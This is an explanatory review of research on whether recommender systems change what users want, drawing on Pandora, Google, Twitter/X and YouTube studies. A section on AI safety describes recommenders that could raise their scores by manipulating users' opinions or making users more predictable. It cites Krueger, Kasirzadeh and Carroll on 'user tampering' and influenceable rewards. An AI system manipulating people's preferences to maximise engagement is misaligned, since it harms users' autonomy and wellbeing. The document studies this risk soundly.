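# Do ranking systems change what users want? The evidence from deployed platforms

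## Ranking systems, and what it means to change what someone wants

A ranking system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube or the rows of films on Netflix. Researchers also call this a recommender system, or recommender. Billions of people use these platforms every day, so even a small effect on their tastes, beliefs or habits could matter a good deal. It is hard to establish whether such an effect exists because engineers build these systems to follow users' tastes, so when a user's feed and tastes change in the same direction, either may have changed first.

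### How a feed is built

A large platform can have billions of items to choose from. It first removes those that break its rules, and a fast, rough filter then picks out candidates that might suit the user. On YouTube, according to Google's course on recommendation systems, this filter cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. The methods keep changing, and *PLUM* (Yi, Baugher and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that generates the identifiers of suitable YouTube videos directly from the user's context.

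A slower model then gives each candidate a score. At most platforms the core of that score is a prediction of engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, define engagement more exactly: it is behaviour that users produce in the ordinary course of using a platform, and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. In simplified form, the score of an item for one user is

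score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

where each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the platform sets. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, offer an illustrative set of weights: 1 for a like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share, with a further term for expected viewing time and deductions for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. Take a cooking clip that a user will like with probability 20%, comment on with probability 2% and share with probability 1%. It earns 0.36 points before viewing time. A news clip with probabilities of 10%, 3% and 4% earns 0.59 and goes first, although the user is only half as likely to like it. Anyone who sets the weights is deciding which behaviour counts.

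Real systems have more terms but a similar form. In describing its "For You" feed, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that its model predicts for each post, from likes and replies to blocking the author. Actions such as blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. A final step compares the posts with one another and lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

The user then watches, skips or likes, and the platform records the response. That record becomes part of the user's history, which the model takes as input, so a change in what someone watches can alter the feed even if the model stays the same. The record also becomes training data. TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes production models that update continuously on fresh feedback. Its benchmark imitates this by training on 47 consecutive batches of 2.6 million examples each, starting each batch with the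 model produced by the previous one. *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for live-stream advertising at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, in a system that serves more than 400 million people a day.

Users can respond only to what they see, so this loop collects no responses to items it doesn't show them. *Soft Curriculum Learning for Optimizing Fresh and Generalized Recommendations* (Bhadury and Rungta, 2026) describes how models on short-video platforms recommend popular items, which produces a flood of training data about those same items and makes the imbalance in the data worse. A feed can therefore drift for some time without any change in users' tastes.

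### Five things that can change

Suppose Ruth opens a video app most evenings to watch football and news. One night she watches a whole clip about sharpening knives, and over the following weeks the app shows her more and more cooking videos. People might say the algorithm made her like cooking videos. That could mean several things, and not all of them involve a change in Ruth.

Suppose a video app shows a user fifty videos an evening, and ten of them are now about cooking, up from two. Her exposure, meaning what the system puts in front of her, has changed. Her consumption, meaning what she watches, has probably changed too. If she used to watch one of the two cooking videos and now watches four of the ten, her cooking consumption has quadrupled, even though she watches a smaller share of the cooking videos she is offered (40% instead of 50%). Consumption depends on both exposure and preference,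 and it can rise entirely because of exposure.

Ruth's beliefs may also have changed. A belief here is what a user thinks an item is like or will do for her. After a few weeks, Ruth knows that flatbread takes twenty minutes and that one cook's recipes work. She wanted a quick dinner all along, and now she knows which video will help. She may also take a place at the top of the feed as a sign of quality, whether or not it is one.

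Ruth's preference, or taste, is what she would choose from a given set of options. If she were shown the original fifty videos again and picked more of the cooking ones than before, her preference would have changed, unless new beliefs caused the switch. A strict claim about taste therefore has to account for what she knows as well as what she can choose from.

A habit is a tendency to use or choose something, and it grows with past use. Ruth may come to open the app after dinner because she did so yesterday. She may also start with the same cook's channel without looking at the alternatives. She can do both without liking cooking videos any more than she did before. Or she may only have a habit of opening the app, whether or not it shows her cooking videos.

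Ruth could go on watching more cooking for months without any lasting change in what she wants, because the platform may keep showing it to her. If she follows the cook's account, its posts can keep reaching her after her interest has faded. X, for instance, draws one of its two main streams of posts from accounts that the user follows. The system's record of her past choices can have a similar effect. In a field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a temporary campaign had lasting effects on engagement because the recommender had learned from the behaviour that the campaign caused.

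Clicks also don't show why someone clicked. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two hypothetical students, Alice and Bob, who open the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because he saw his friends in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, so the system has no basis for treating them differently until it offers both of them an article on federal politics, which Alice is more likely to read.

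A ranking system may correctly predict what a person will click and still miss what that person wants on reflection. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are the wants people have, and second-order desires, which are wants about those wants. For example, a person may watch an hour of cooking videos every night and wish that they did not want to. Brown argues that systems built on behavioural signals frustrate second-order desires. Field evidence also shows a gap between engagement and stated preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking selected.

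### Why AI safety researchers ask the question

AI safety researchers worry that a system may score well in a way its designers did not intend. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict. The second can happen when users who are hard to predict leave, or when the interests of those who stay change. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for cases in which a recommender manipulates users' opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement.

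Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work through an example with numbers. Another Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him one, he rates the experience at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Over H rounds the total is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

which is positive whenever H is greater than 2. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken at the time he gives it, will therefore always show him conspiracy theories, although at the outset he would have asked it never to do so. Using only his initial ratings removes that problem and creates another, since a Bob who arrives as a believer will get conspiracy theories for good. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. All eight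 either lead to influence that seems undesirable or make the system too cautious to be of much use.

The same argument applies to chatbots that developers train on human ratings. Recommenders are especially interesting because they have already operated at enormous scale, so researchers can look for the effect in actual users. Influence is not objectionable in itself. *Hidden Incentives* gives the example of a collision alarm, which should change how drivers behave. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats changes in preferences as natural and proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may push them.

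A ranking system's incentive to change what users want depends heavily on how far ahead its reward reaches. A recommender that gets credit only for the next click gains nothing from a change in the user that increases engagement next month. Platforms have been extending that horizon. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system with added rewards for recommendations that lead to further activity later in a session. The system also doubled the training weight of examples in which a user engaged with something outside their established interests. In a live test, the proportion of weekly users who engaged with two or more "use cases", roughly distinct areas of interest, rose by 0.18%. This deployed system explicitly rewards broadening what people engage with, but the test doesn't show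 whether their tastes broadened, because it also changed the feed, and a wider feed would produce some wider engagement by itself.

Evidence that users have changed does not show that a system was optimising for the change. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive to change users being present, revealed and pursued. It is present if changing users would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the training method would allow the system to learn the behaviour at better than chance, given enough capacity and experience. It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way. Users can change even when none of these conditions holds. For example, a user might come to enjoy cooking videos after watching many of them, whoever or whatever had picked them.

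In theoretical models, a recommender can change users' tastes without being designed to. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse an algorithm that assumes tastes are fixed, and pair it with model users whose tastes move towards whatever it recommends. Those tastes can polarise if the algorithm sticks closely to what has worked before. In simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a short-sighted recommender also moved users' preferences, though less than one with a long horizon did. To show that a real platform's system pursues such changes, a researcher would need to know the system's reward and how training assigns credit for later behaviour, not just how users changed. These demonstrations all rely on simulated or hypothetical people, and the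 2022 paper acknowledged that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured.

### Three expectations

One view is that ranking changes what people want. People grow to like what they see often, and the system then shows them more of it, which strengthens the liking. If this is right, Ruth should pick more cooking videos than before even from an unpersonalised set, and should keep doing so after her feed returns to normal.

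A more modest view is that ranking mostly reflects what users already want. On this view, Ruth would always have enjoyed cooking videos, and the knife-sharpening clip only revealed this. If so, she should watch more cooking videos when the app offers more of them, and her viewing should fall back nearly to its earlier level when the app offers fewer.

Ranking may also change habits and connections more than tastes. Ruth would spend more evenings on the app and follow a dozen cooks, whose videos would keep filling her feed, but she would choose much the same videos from a neutral set as she did at the start. The three views can each be right about different things, since a taste in music may be easier to change than a political opinion.

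Simple correlations are weak evidence on whether ranking systems change what users want. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds, which show posts from followed accounts with the newest first, to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%. The heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Long use may have taught them to like algorithmic feeds, but it may also be that people who already liked such feeds became heavy users, or that heavy users favour whatever they are accustomed to.

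Stronger evidence comes from several kinds of study, which observe different parts of the loop. Sock-puppet audits use automated accounts that follow a script and record what the platform recommends. They measure exposure, but cannot show changes in taste because no person is involved. Browsing-log panels record the web or app activity of consenting people, and in data donation, users request their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. Both methods show what real users did, but rarely why. Field experiments randomly assign people to different feeds, so researchers can attribute differences between the groups to the feeds. Some then return everyone to the same ranking to see which effects remain. Natural experiments use changes made for other reasons, such as a feed redesign. Studies that pay people to quit an app or limit their time on it provide the most direct evidence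 about habit. Researchers can use surveys, alone or with any of these methods, to ask about beliefs and opinions, which click records do not contain.

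## How to tell a changed preference from a changed feed

Since consumption depends on both exposure and preference, write it as c(M, p), where M is the menu, meaning the items a ranking system shows and their order, and p is the person's preference. When a platform brings in a new ranking, the menu goes from M₀ to M₁, and the preference may go from p₀ to p₁. The total change in consumption then splits into two parts:

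c(M₁, p₁) − c(M₀, p₀) = [c(M₁, p₁) − c(M₀, p₁)] + [c(M₀, p₁) − c(M₀, p₀)]

The first bracket, the menu part, is the difference between what people with their present preferences choose from the new menu and what they would choose from the old one. The second bracket, the preference part, is the difference between what people would choose from the old menu now and what they would have chosen from it if the new ranking had never existed.

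In a hypothetical experiment, a music service gives half of a large group of listeners a new ranking that favours folk music, while the other half keep the old one. Six months later, folk makes up 30% of plays in the treated group and 8% in the control group. The service then switches the treated group back to the old ranking, and folk's share falls to 11% in that group and stays at 8% in the control group. Of the original 22-point gap, 19 points came from the feed and 3 from a change in the listeners' preferences.

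Tastes also change with age, season and fashion, so a control group is needed to show what p₀ would have become anyway. But the control group's feed is also ranked, so the experiment only compares two rankings and can't show how preferences would develop without one. In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues suggest a different baseline, the preferences users would develop if a recommender picked items at random.

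A study can also calculate the split in the other order. Suppose that listeners with their old tastes would have played 26% folk on the new feed. The change in the feed then accounts for 18 points (26 − 8) and the change in tastes for 4 (30 − 26). The two orders give different answers because a new liking for folk affects listening more when the feed offers more folk. Both answers are correct, so a study needs to state which feed it used to compare the old and new tastes.

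In practice, the preference part also includes any change in a listener's beliefs or habits, so it is broader than taste alone.

### What the logs leave out

A platform's logs record menus and choices, but not preferences. For a user who has stayed on the new feed, they also lack c(M₀, p₁), what she would now choose from the old one. If her folk share rises from 8% to 30%, the logs don't show whether her taste is unchanged and the new feed simply offers more folk, or whether she has come to love folk and would now look for it on any feed.

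The share of recommended folk songs that a listener plays can rise without any change in her taste. If she played 40% of the folk songs the service offered six months ago and plays 60% now, she may like folk more. But the system has also had six months to learn which singers she skips, so it may be choosing folk songs that suit her better.

Researchers can also estimate preferences from recorded choices if they assume a choice model, which is a formula for how likely a person with given preferences is to pick each item from a given list. Carroll and colleagues do this in their simulations. They represent preferences and items as lists of numbers, multiply the two to get an item's value to the user, and train a neural network to find the preferences that best explain the recorded choices. The estimates depend on the formula. If people often tap whatever is at the top of the screen and the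 formula doesn't account for this, a change in the order of the feed can look like a change in preferences.

A platform's profile of a user isn't enough to tell whether the user's preferences have changed. Lankireddy and colleagues point out that many recommendation algorithms treat each user's opinion of an item as fixed. When such a system revises a profile, the user's opinions may have changed, or the system may have corrected an old mistake.

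The American internet radio service Pandora had both logs and experimental results, and comparing them shows how wrong the logs can be. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to hear different numbers of ads between June 2014 and April 2016. The group with the most ads heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest. One extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by 2.1%.

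The researchers then tried to estimate the same effect using only ordinary differences in how many ads the 18 million people in the control group heard. A simple regression put the effect at 3.5%. Controlling for age, postcode and earlier listening, which should improve the estimate, changed it to 6.3%. A third method, based on differences in advertisers' demand between regions and age groups, gave 11.5%. The control-group data also pointed to fewer paid subscriptions with more ads, although the experiment had found that more ads increased them.

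One likely reason is that listening time also affected how often people heard ads. Advertisers limit how often one person can hear the same ad, so people who listened for many hours ran out of eligible ads and heard fewer per hour. The problem is worse in a personalised feed, because past behaviour affects everything the feed offers.

### The same-feed comparison

Random assignment shows that the new ranking caused the total difference (22 points in the folk example), but not how much of it comes from changed preferences. To find that out, researchers need a same-feed comparison, in which they give both groups the same ranking after the experiment and measure any remaining difference.

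Google's search advertising team used this method to study "ads blindness", in which people learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe three stages. First, both groups see the existing ads, to check that the groups are alike. Then one group sees a different set of ads, typically for about three months. Finally, both groups see the existing ads again. If one group now clicks less often than the other, the cause must be the ads it saw earlier, since both groups are now seeing the same ads. In the notation above, the last stage measures c(M₀, p₁) − c(M₀, p₀).

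Google's team found that it could not measure the slow change in users by leaving the groups on different ads and watching the gap between them change. The direct effect of the new ads also varied with the season and with other updates to the system. Those variations could easily be larger than the change in users, and the team found them practically impossible to remove by modeling.

The three-stage method gives no results until the treatment is over. So the team also picked a fresh random sample of browsers each day, showed them the new ads for that day only, and compared them with browsers that had been getting the new ads all along. Both groups saw the new ads that day and differed only in what they had seen before, so the comparison measured the change in users on the new menu, c(M₁, p₁) − c(M₁, p₀), while it was happening. Across ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to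 click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

According to the team's longer paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, the quality of the ads that people had previously seen or clicked made them more or less willing to click, with better ads increasing their willingness. On smartphones the long-term effects were strong enough that Google halved the number of ads over two years. This is good evidence that a platform can change how people respond to an identical page. But people probably changed their beliefs about whether ads are worth clicking, not how much they like ads.

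Researchers can also report how much of an effect lasts. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), a study of an online advertising campaign, uses the model

Y(after) = α + γ × Y(before) + β × τ × Z + error

where Y is the behaviour of interest, Z is 1 for treated users and 0 for others, and τ is the effect during the campaign. The coefficient β is the fraction of that effect that persists. In the folk example it would be 3/22, or about 14%. That number tells a reader more than "a significant effect remained", although it becomes very unstable if the original effect was close to zero.

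### Changes that take a year

The Pandora experiment kept listeners on their assigned ad loads for 21 months and tracked how the difference in listening between groups grew. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening hours by about 0.02% at the start and by 0.07% at the end. The effect took 12 to 15 months to settle, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three.

The difference in ad load between the groups varied somewhat, since advertisers buy more in December than in January. But it didn't triple, so most of the growth must have come from changes in how people listened. Only about 18% of the fall in hours came from less listening per active day, while 42% came from fewer active days and 40% from people who did not use Pandora at all in the final month. Goli and colleagues conclude that people learned the service had become worse and adjusted their habits. The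 experiment was not designed to detect a change in musical taste, and its results show no sign of one.

Effects on different outcomes also take different amounts of time to settle. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening again took more than a year, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. Changes to recommendations can also take months to have their full effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, cites a YouTube test of more varied home-page recommendations. The number of people who watched at least one video a day rose, and the effect was still growing after more than four months.

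This is a serious problem for studies of taste, many of which last a few weeks. In economic models of habit, the effect of past listening accumulates, making further listening more enjoyable. If a taste for folk forms that way, a month-long test could accurately measure the effect of a changed menu but miss nearly all of the change in preference.

Companies would like to avoid waiting a year, so they try to predict the long-run effect from a short test. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, build on Google's method. They define the long-term effect as

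long-term effect = τ + the limit of δ(t) as t grows

where τ is the effect on a user's first day and δ(t) is what t further days of exposure add. People join a test on different days, so on day 8 a researcher can compare those who joined on day 1 with those who have just arrived. On day 9 the people who joined on day 2 and the new arrivals provide another comparison with the same seven-day gap. The method combines all such pairs and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulations based on the clicks of 41,768 users, its confidence intervals were half as wide as those from Google's daily method.

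The last step is to fit a curve that flattens out over time and read off the level where it settles. The simulations used an effect with exactly that shape, so the curve was bound to fit. Data from a real two-week test would not reveal a taste that takes a year to form. *Evaluating for the long term* also reports that practitioners mostly ask whether short and long tests agree on the direction or statistical significance of an effect. Such agreement may be enough to decide whether to launch a feature, but not to estimate how much people have changed.

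Sample size also matters, because a small study that finds no lasting change may still be compatible with a fairly large change. Pandora listeners differed so much in how long they listened that the standard deviation of final-month hours was about three times the average. With that much variation, and no adjustment for earlier behaviour, a test with 1,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 40%. To have the same chance of detecting a 2% change, it would need roughly 375,000 people in each group. Lasting effects are usually smaller than immediate ones, so they take more people to detect. If the spread of the data is the same, detecting the 3-point effect in the folk example takes about 54 times as many people as detecting the 22-point effect, because the required sample grows with the square of the ratio between them.

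### When the feed remembers

Google's comparison works because both groups see the same ads in the last stage. Putting two groups of listeners back on the old ranking system does not guarantee that they are offered the same music. The treated listeners now have six months of folk in their histories, so the system will offer them more folk than it offers the control group.

This is system carry-over: a lasting difference in what the recommender serves because it has a record of past behaviour, even if the user has not changed. Call the treated group's feed after the switch M₀′. The gap that remains is then

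[c(M₀′, p₁) − c(M₀, p₁)] + [c(M₀, p₁) − c(M₀, p₀)]

and only the second bracket is about the person. To extend the invented example, suppose the service shows both groups an identical list of songs and the folk shares are 9% and 8%. Two of the 3 remaining points then came from the system's records and only one from the listeners. Methods that compare long-standing users with new arrivals have the same weakness, since a recommender knows more about the people who have been there longer.

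Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help, because the extra folk songs lead to extra folk plays, which also go into the history. The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* tracked engagement in the weeks after a one-week test of reminder videos, when this kind of carry-over could appear. If the extra songs eventually change a listener's taste, carry-over will have caused a real change after the experiment ended.

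The chronological feed that researchers use as a comparison also comes to reflect the algorithm's choices over time, because it depends on whom people follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, point out that users tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

To deal with carry-over, a platform can clear both groups' histories or offer everyone the same unpersonalised list. Researchers can also record what each person saw as well as what they chose. On YouTube, they have used counterfactual bots, which copy a real user's history and then follow recommendations by a fixed rule. Offering everyone the same list is the most direct test of preference, but it is artificial, and it could miss a shift in someone's taste towards one obscure kind of folk music if the list includes none of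 it.

### Who leaves, who plays the system and who influences whom

Dropout can look like a change in taste. Suppose 100 treated listeners have an average folk share of 8%, and 20 of them never play folk. If those 20 get tired of the new feed and leave, the average among the remaining 80 rises to 10%, although nobody's taste has changed.

The usual defence against dropout is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as originally assigned, including people who left. This works for listening hours, because a person who leaves has zero hours. It works less well for the share of listening that goes to folk, because that share is undefined for someone who plays nothing. Dropout is therefore a bigger problem for studies of what people like than for studies of how much they use a service.

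Simionato and colleagues show how misleading it can be to ignore users who leave. In their simulated test, extra adverts raised clicks at first but drove some users away. A standard analysis of the first week found a gain of 0.32, but the estimated long-term effect among people who stayed was close to zero, at 0.02. Counting those who left, expected clicks over users' remaining time on the service fell by 0.70. At Pandora, the group with the most ads ended with 2% fewer weekly listeners than the control group. Goli and colleagues checked whether this had distorted their findings by using a second method that followed the same people over time, and got nearly the same results. At Google, the browsers that kept their identifying cookies for months might have been unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their findings, because ad quality predicted the changes and there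 is no obvious reason it should predict which cookies survive.

People also react to newness itself. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) distinguish novelty, an early interest that wears off, from primacy, where engagement grows as people get used to a change. A burst of folk listening in the first week may be curiosity. Novelty can also affect listening when the experiment ends, because the old feed has become unfamiliar. After months of folk, a listener may enjoy a week of other music, and a test in that week would understate how much she now likes folk.

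A further difficulty is that users know the feed is learning from them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, by Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, compares two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each song to get the most value at that moment. A strategic user responds to get the most value over the whole series of recommendations, given how she thinks the algorithm works. She might skip a guilty pleasure to avoid getting twenty more like it.

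To test whether people act strategically to influence their recommendations, the researchers built a music player and recruited 750 participants. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the data would show what people in general like. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the system learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from listening time. Those told about likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told about listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour, and 60% of the people who received it said afterwards that they had acted strategically.

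The experiment drew attention to the algorithm, so strategic behaviour may be less common in everyday use, though some participants described keeping separate accounts for different moods. Strategic behaviour still matters for the same-feed comparison. Over six months, the treated listeners may have learned that liking one folk song brings many more. They may then like fewer folk songs on the old feed even though they enjoy folk as much as before, or more. One remedy is to take the final measurement when participants know that their choices won't affect what they are shown later.

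Interference occurs when people in the two groups affect each other. Treated listeners may send folk songs to friends in the control group. Both groups' plays may also train the same model, which then recommends more folk to everyone. If the control group's share of folk rises from 8% to 10% as a result, the experiment will understate the effect of the new ranking. Assigning whole towns or groups of friends to the same condition reduces the problem but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

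Producers also respond to ranking, and most experiments on users cannot detect this. Hohnhold and colleagues note that a test that randomises users is poorly suited to measuring how advertisers and publishers react. Similarly, musicians will not record more folk because 1% of listeners have a new feed, but they might if the whole service adopted it. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where ranking may change what people post and so alter even a chronological feed. An experiment can therefore correctly find that switching one person's feed has little effect, even when switching everyone's would have a much larger one.

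### Engagement is a poor measure of wants

Even when feeds are identical and no one drops out, researchers have to decide how to measure preferences. Platforms and researchers usually count engagement, but people engage with many things they would rather not see.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed for 806 users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The engagement-based selection scored slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the same ranking made people spend more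 time on the platform.

The ranking also selected political tweets that expressed much more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier. These tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. If a researcher had measured preference by clicks and viewing time, these users would have appeared to want angry politics, even though they said they didn't when asked.

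The study compares two feeds at one moment, so it doesn't show that anyone's wants changed. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. People's stated wants are also an imperfect guide, since they may give answers that sound good. When the researchers reordered the tweets by participants' stated wishes, the feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

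More recent evidence from X (formerly Twitter) points the same way. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. Replies seem to be a large part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm appeared to learn a good deal from replies.

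The study was observational, so it cannot establish how much of the mismatch was due to replies. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that the system's prediction of replies had been the largest source of posts designed to provoke anger. He said that X had since multiplied the weight of that prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and that such material had fallen roughly tenfold.

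## Does YouTube lead viewers toward more extreme videos?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube seemed to offer people ever stronger versions of whatever they had watched. Videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She thought YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, call her article one of the clearest statements of this view. They point out that it implies both that recommendations become more extreme and that watching them changes people's opinions and behaviour. Most research has tested only the first claim.

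### The first audits

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 330,000 videos on 349 channels, along with comments from nearly 6 million users. It compared two milder groups of channels, known as the "intellectual dark web" and the "alt-lite", with alt-right channels, which promote white nationalism. People who commented on the milder channels were more likely to comment on alt-right channels later. YouTube also recommended alt-right channels to viewers of the milder ones, but the study found no direct recommendations from mainstream media channels to alt-right ones.

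These people may have moved for other reasons. Someone could find an alt-right channel through a link on another site, or because its owner appeared as a guest on a milder show. Ledwich and Zaitsev simulated logged-out users in *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019) and reached the opposite conclusion. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues suggest in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) that such studies may disagree because their methods are so different.

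A more basic limitation of both audits is that they collected recommendations using accounts with no viewing history, so they could not capture what YouTube offers its actual users, as Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) note in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Most of the early research had the same limitation, according to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*.

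In 2019 YouTube announced changes to its system so that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that people spent 50% less time watching such videos through recommendations, and 70% less when the recommended videos came from channels they didn't subscribe to. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* that nobody had independently checked these claims against records of what people watched. Researchers cannot rerun the old system, so a finding that YouTube did little to radicalise people in 2022 doesn't show that Tufekci was wrong about 2018.

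Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, repeated parts of a mid-2019 study in March 2021, using many of the same topics, searches and videos. They expected to find less misinformation, given YouTube's promises, but overall they did not. The results were worse for vaccination and partly for conspiracy theories about 9/11, and better for those about the moon landing and chemtrails. YouTube had already begun making changes in 2019, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate before from after, but it does suggest that the improvement varied a good deal by topic.

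### What partisan accounts are offered

Haroon and colleagues gave their automated accounts a history. They trained 100,000 sock puppets, each of which watched 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece. The videos for each account came from one of five political categories, from very left to very right. To place a video on this scale, the researchers looked at which prominent partisans its sharers followed on Twitter:

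slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

where R and L are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing figures followed. A score of −1 is as far left as possible, and +1 is as far right.

The homepage recommendations leaned the same way as the videos used to train the accounts, but less strongly. The first recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Each extra point of slant in the training videos added 0.58 points to the slant of the first recommendation and 0.36 points to that of the first eight, compared with one point if the recommendations had matched the training videos exactly.

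To test whether recommendations became more extreme, each account then started from one of its training videos and followed the "up next" recommendation about 20 times. The average slant changed very little, from −0.75 to −0.79 for the left-wing videos that very-left accounts watched and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the right-wing videos that very-right accounts watched. However, the very-right accounts received 37% more very-right videos at the end of the path than at the start.

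The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and then fell. About 36% of accounts encountered at least one such channel. The list includes QAnon and white identitarian channels, but also categories called "socialist" and "religious conservative", so a video from a listed channel was not necessarily extreme. The share can also rise without recommendations moving further left or right, because a conspiracy video may be no further left or right than the news video before it.

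Audits also differ on the direction of any political bias. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right, even for accounts trained on equal amounts of very-left and very-right material. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, which used 360 bots with new YouTube accounts, found a tilt to the left. It sorted its bots using the categories from Hosseinmardi and colleagues' work rather than Twitter audiences, and such differences could change which videos count as partisan.

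Real users also give YouTube information that most bots don't. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) examines whether visits to news sites that use Google services affect the political videos and misinformation that YouTube recommends. If so, a bot that only watches videos will get a different feed than a person who watches the same videos and also reads partisan news sites.

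More importantly, Haroon's accounts always followed the next recommendation. The results show where a person who did the same would end up, but not whether people do this.

### What people actually watched

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used records from the audience measurement company Nielsen to study what people watched. These covered 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube on a desktop computer between January 2016 and December 2019, mostly before YouTube's changes could have had much effect. The records included over 21 million video views, as well as visits to other websites.

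About 0.05% of users belonged to the group whose political viewing was mainly far-right, and this group did not grow. But far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. A similar number of people were watching more, perhaps because recommendations had strengthened their taste for such videos. The channels could also have produced more or better videos, or committed viewers could have replaced casual ones.

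The researchers looked for three signs that recommendations were responsible. First, they checked which page people had visited just before each far-right video. In 36% of cases it was another YouTube video, and in 41% an outside website. The paper counts the YouTube homepage, at 8%, among the other sources, but the homepage also consists largely of recommendations. If it is included, recommendations could account for up to about 44% of far-right views. The equivalent figure for left-wing videos was 51%, so far-right viewing did not depend unusually heavily on recommendations.

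In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the beginning. This is good evidence against people drifting to the far right within a session, though 80% of sessions consisted of a single video and were too short to show any drift. It is weaker evidence about drift over months.

Finally, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared viewing on YouTube with browsing elsewhere. People in the far-right YouTube group were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites. The researchers take this as a sign that viewing reflects people's existing preferences. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't show whether the preferences or the YouTube viewing came first, and some people may have discovered the websites through YouTube.

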